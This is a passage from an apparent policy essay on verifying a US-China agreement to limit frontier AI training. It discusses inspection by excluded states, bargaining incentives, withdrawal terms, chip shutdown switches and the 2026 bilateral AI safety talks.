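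In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, on the American legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules on developing and releasing frontier AI can be made open to verification and independent audit. A private auditor or national regulator may be independent of the developer, but a foreign government will also want to know whether it is independent of the developer's state. The Chinese government might place no trust in an American firm's audit of an American company, even if the audit satisfied Congress.

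### Would inspection by excluded states make unequal rights fair?

Belfield expects critics to attack an agreement on advanced chips as they have attacked the NPT, for unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not. One possible answer is to let the excluded states inspect the leaders. The argument is that they would accept fewer rights if they could see for themselves that the leaders were keeping their promises.

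Taking part in inspections would give excluded states their own evidence of whether the leaders had stopped at the agreed limit, and perhaps an early warning if one had not. Their specialists would also gain experience. Inspection would no longer be something that powerful states do only to weaker ones, which helped the NPT negotiations after Washington and London offered to admit the IAEA.

That precedent supports a narrower claim than its defenders need. The two offers spread the burden of inspection, but the treaty still let five states keep their weapons and barred others from having any. Brazil thought the treaty unfair and stayed out for another three decades.

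Much would remain unequal in an AI agreement too. The leading states would still have the strongest models, along with the income and military uses they bring. Scher and colleagues' draft would let companies keep using models they had trained before the agreement. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit. An excluded state might inspect the data centres that run those models, but it could never train one of the same size. Initially, only the United States and China would have a vote on changes to the agreement, so they could agree to raise the limit instead of breaching it in secret.

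Defenders of such a deal can reply that the training limits would apply equally to every country, unlike the NPT's rules on weapons. Excluded states could also use the many older models whose weights developers have published, though the agreement would stop them from doing much further training. And if a race to build more powerful AI might kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, a poor country would benefit from stopping it even on unequal terms.

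The argument from danger persuades only governments that believe in the danger and expect the leaders to stop. Inspection can help convince them that the leaders will stop. It is less useful in a scheme that lets the leaders continue, because outsiders would then be confirming that the leaders were getting further ahead.

Another reply is to share the benefits of AI. Belfield wants the proposed agency to spread access to AI as well as check its safety, much as the IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy. France's summit organiser called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. These measures would address material inequality more directly than a place on an inspection team. But they could also make the recipients more dependent on the leaders, and so weaker as inspectors, unless guarantees prevented the leaders from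 withdrawing the money and chips after an unwelcome report.

The fairness claim is therefore partly right. Outsider inspection lets excluded states check whether the leaders are keeping an unequal bargain, and many of them might reject a bargain they could not check. But inspection cannot make the terms good for them. A vote on the limits would do more to make the bargain fair, although the leaders would probably be less willing to grant that than access to a data centre.

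### Why would a leader agree, and why would it stay?

The country in front gives up the most by stopping. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short may be worth giving up for a reliable agreement. But a government that expects AI to speed up AI development so much that a small lead becomes permanent has a strong reason to keep going.

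Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to either country and losing is worth nothing, and that Washington thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning while Beijing thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. Washington then expects racing to be worth 70 and Beijing expects it to be worth 50, for a total of 120. If a deal has only 100 to divide between them, it cannot give both what they expect from racing.

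Now suppose both governments see a 10 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster, which each would rate at minus 100. The value of racing becomes:

Washington: 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 53

Beijing: 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35

Together they now need at least 88, so a deal is possible. If they thought a disaster was no worse than losing, they would still need 108 and would keep racing. Agreement therefore depends on how confident each government is of winning, how likely it thinks a disaster is, and how bad it expects one to be. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt development.

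A leading state might have other reasons to accept some inspection. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials argue talks on AI safety give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Inspections would provide much more such insight. China might hope for access to better chips in return. These motives could lead the two sides to negotiate, but each would also notice how much the other was learning.

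A state that joined might later decide to leave as circumstances changed. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to remove its large groups of AI chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A leading state that was withdrawing to resume training would be unlikely to do that voluntarily. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in well under a day, so the notice period would protect the other states only if the departing state obeyed the rules until the end.

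The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that tries to build superintelligence, even after it has withdrawn. The threat of strikes may frighten a small country, but neither the United States nor China could attack the other without risking nuclear war. Scher and colleagues mention stronger technical barriers. For example, the two sides could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew.

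These measures would give a country much more to lose by leaving. They would also give a rival control over machines that the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to depend on. A government that worried about admitting a rival's inspectors would worry far more about letting that rival switch off its machines. The shared-location idea is somewhat easier to accept, but it gives the host countries a reason to bargain and makes their data centres targets in a war.

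Domestic opponents could stop an agreement before it took effect. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which added conditions on inspections when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies and their investors could oppose strict limits because they would lose money. If the government took control of privately owned chips, the Constitution would probably require it to compensate the owners. Opposition in China is harder to observe, but its armed forces and security services would have secrets to protect.

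A leading state may find it easier to start with a smaller, reversible step, such as allowing a few visits to count chips at commercial sites. These visits would test whether the inspectors could be trusted before either side accepted a limit it might regret. But they would reveal little about secret training runs, so they could not justify giving up much in return.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

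The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but their announcements so far do not include inspections. The talks grew out of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. It warned that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could disrupt the discussions.

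Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommended "AI safety in parallel", describing the approach as modest and pragmatic. If each country takes its own safety measures, neither has to admit foreign inspectors, but they also get no independent evidence about each other.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen that issue most.

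Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The governments used different names for AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

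The next exchange was due by the end of November, and press reports do not make clear whether it took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Each government can choose what to report, so the channel cannot reveal a breach that a government wants to hide. The channel could still help later if it lets technical officials from both sides get to know one another, as Brazilian and Argentine engineers did before their governments agreed to inspections.

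Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold back AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. An inspector would find it very hard to check that promise without seeing how the armed forces give and carry out orders.

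*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their technological lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they have yet to settle their tariff truce.
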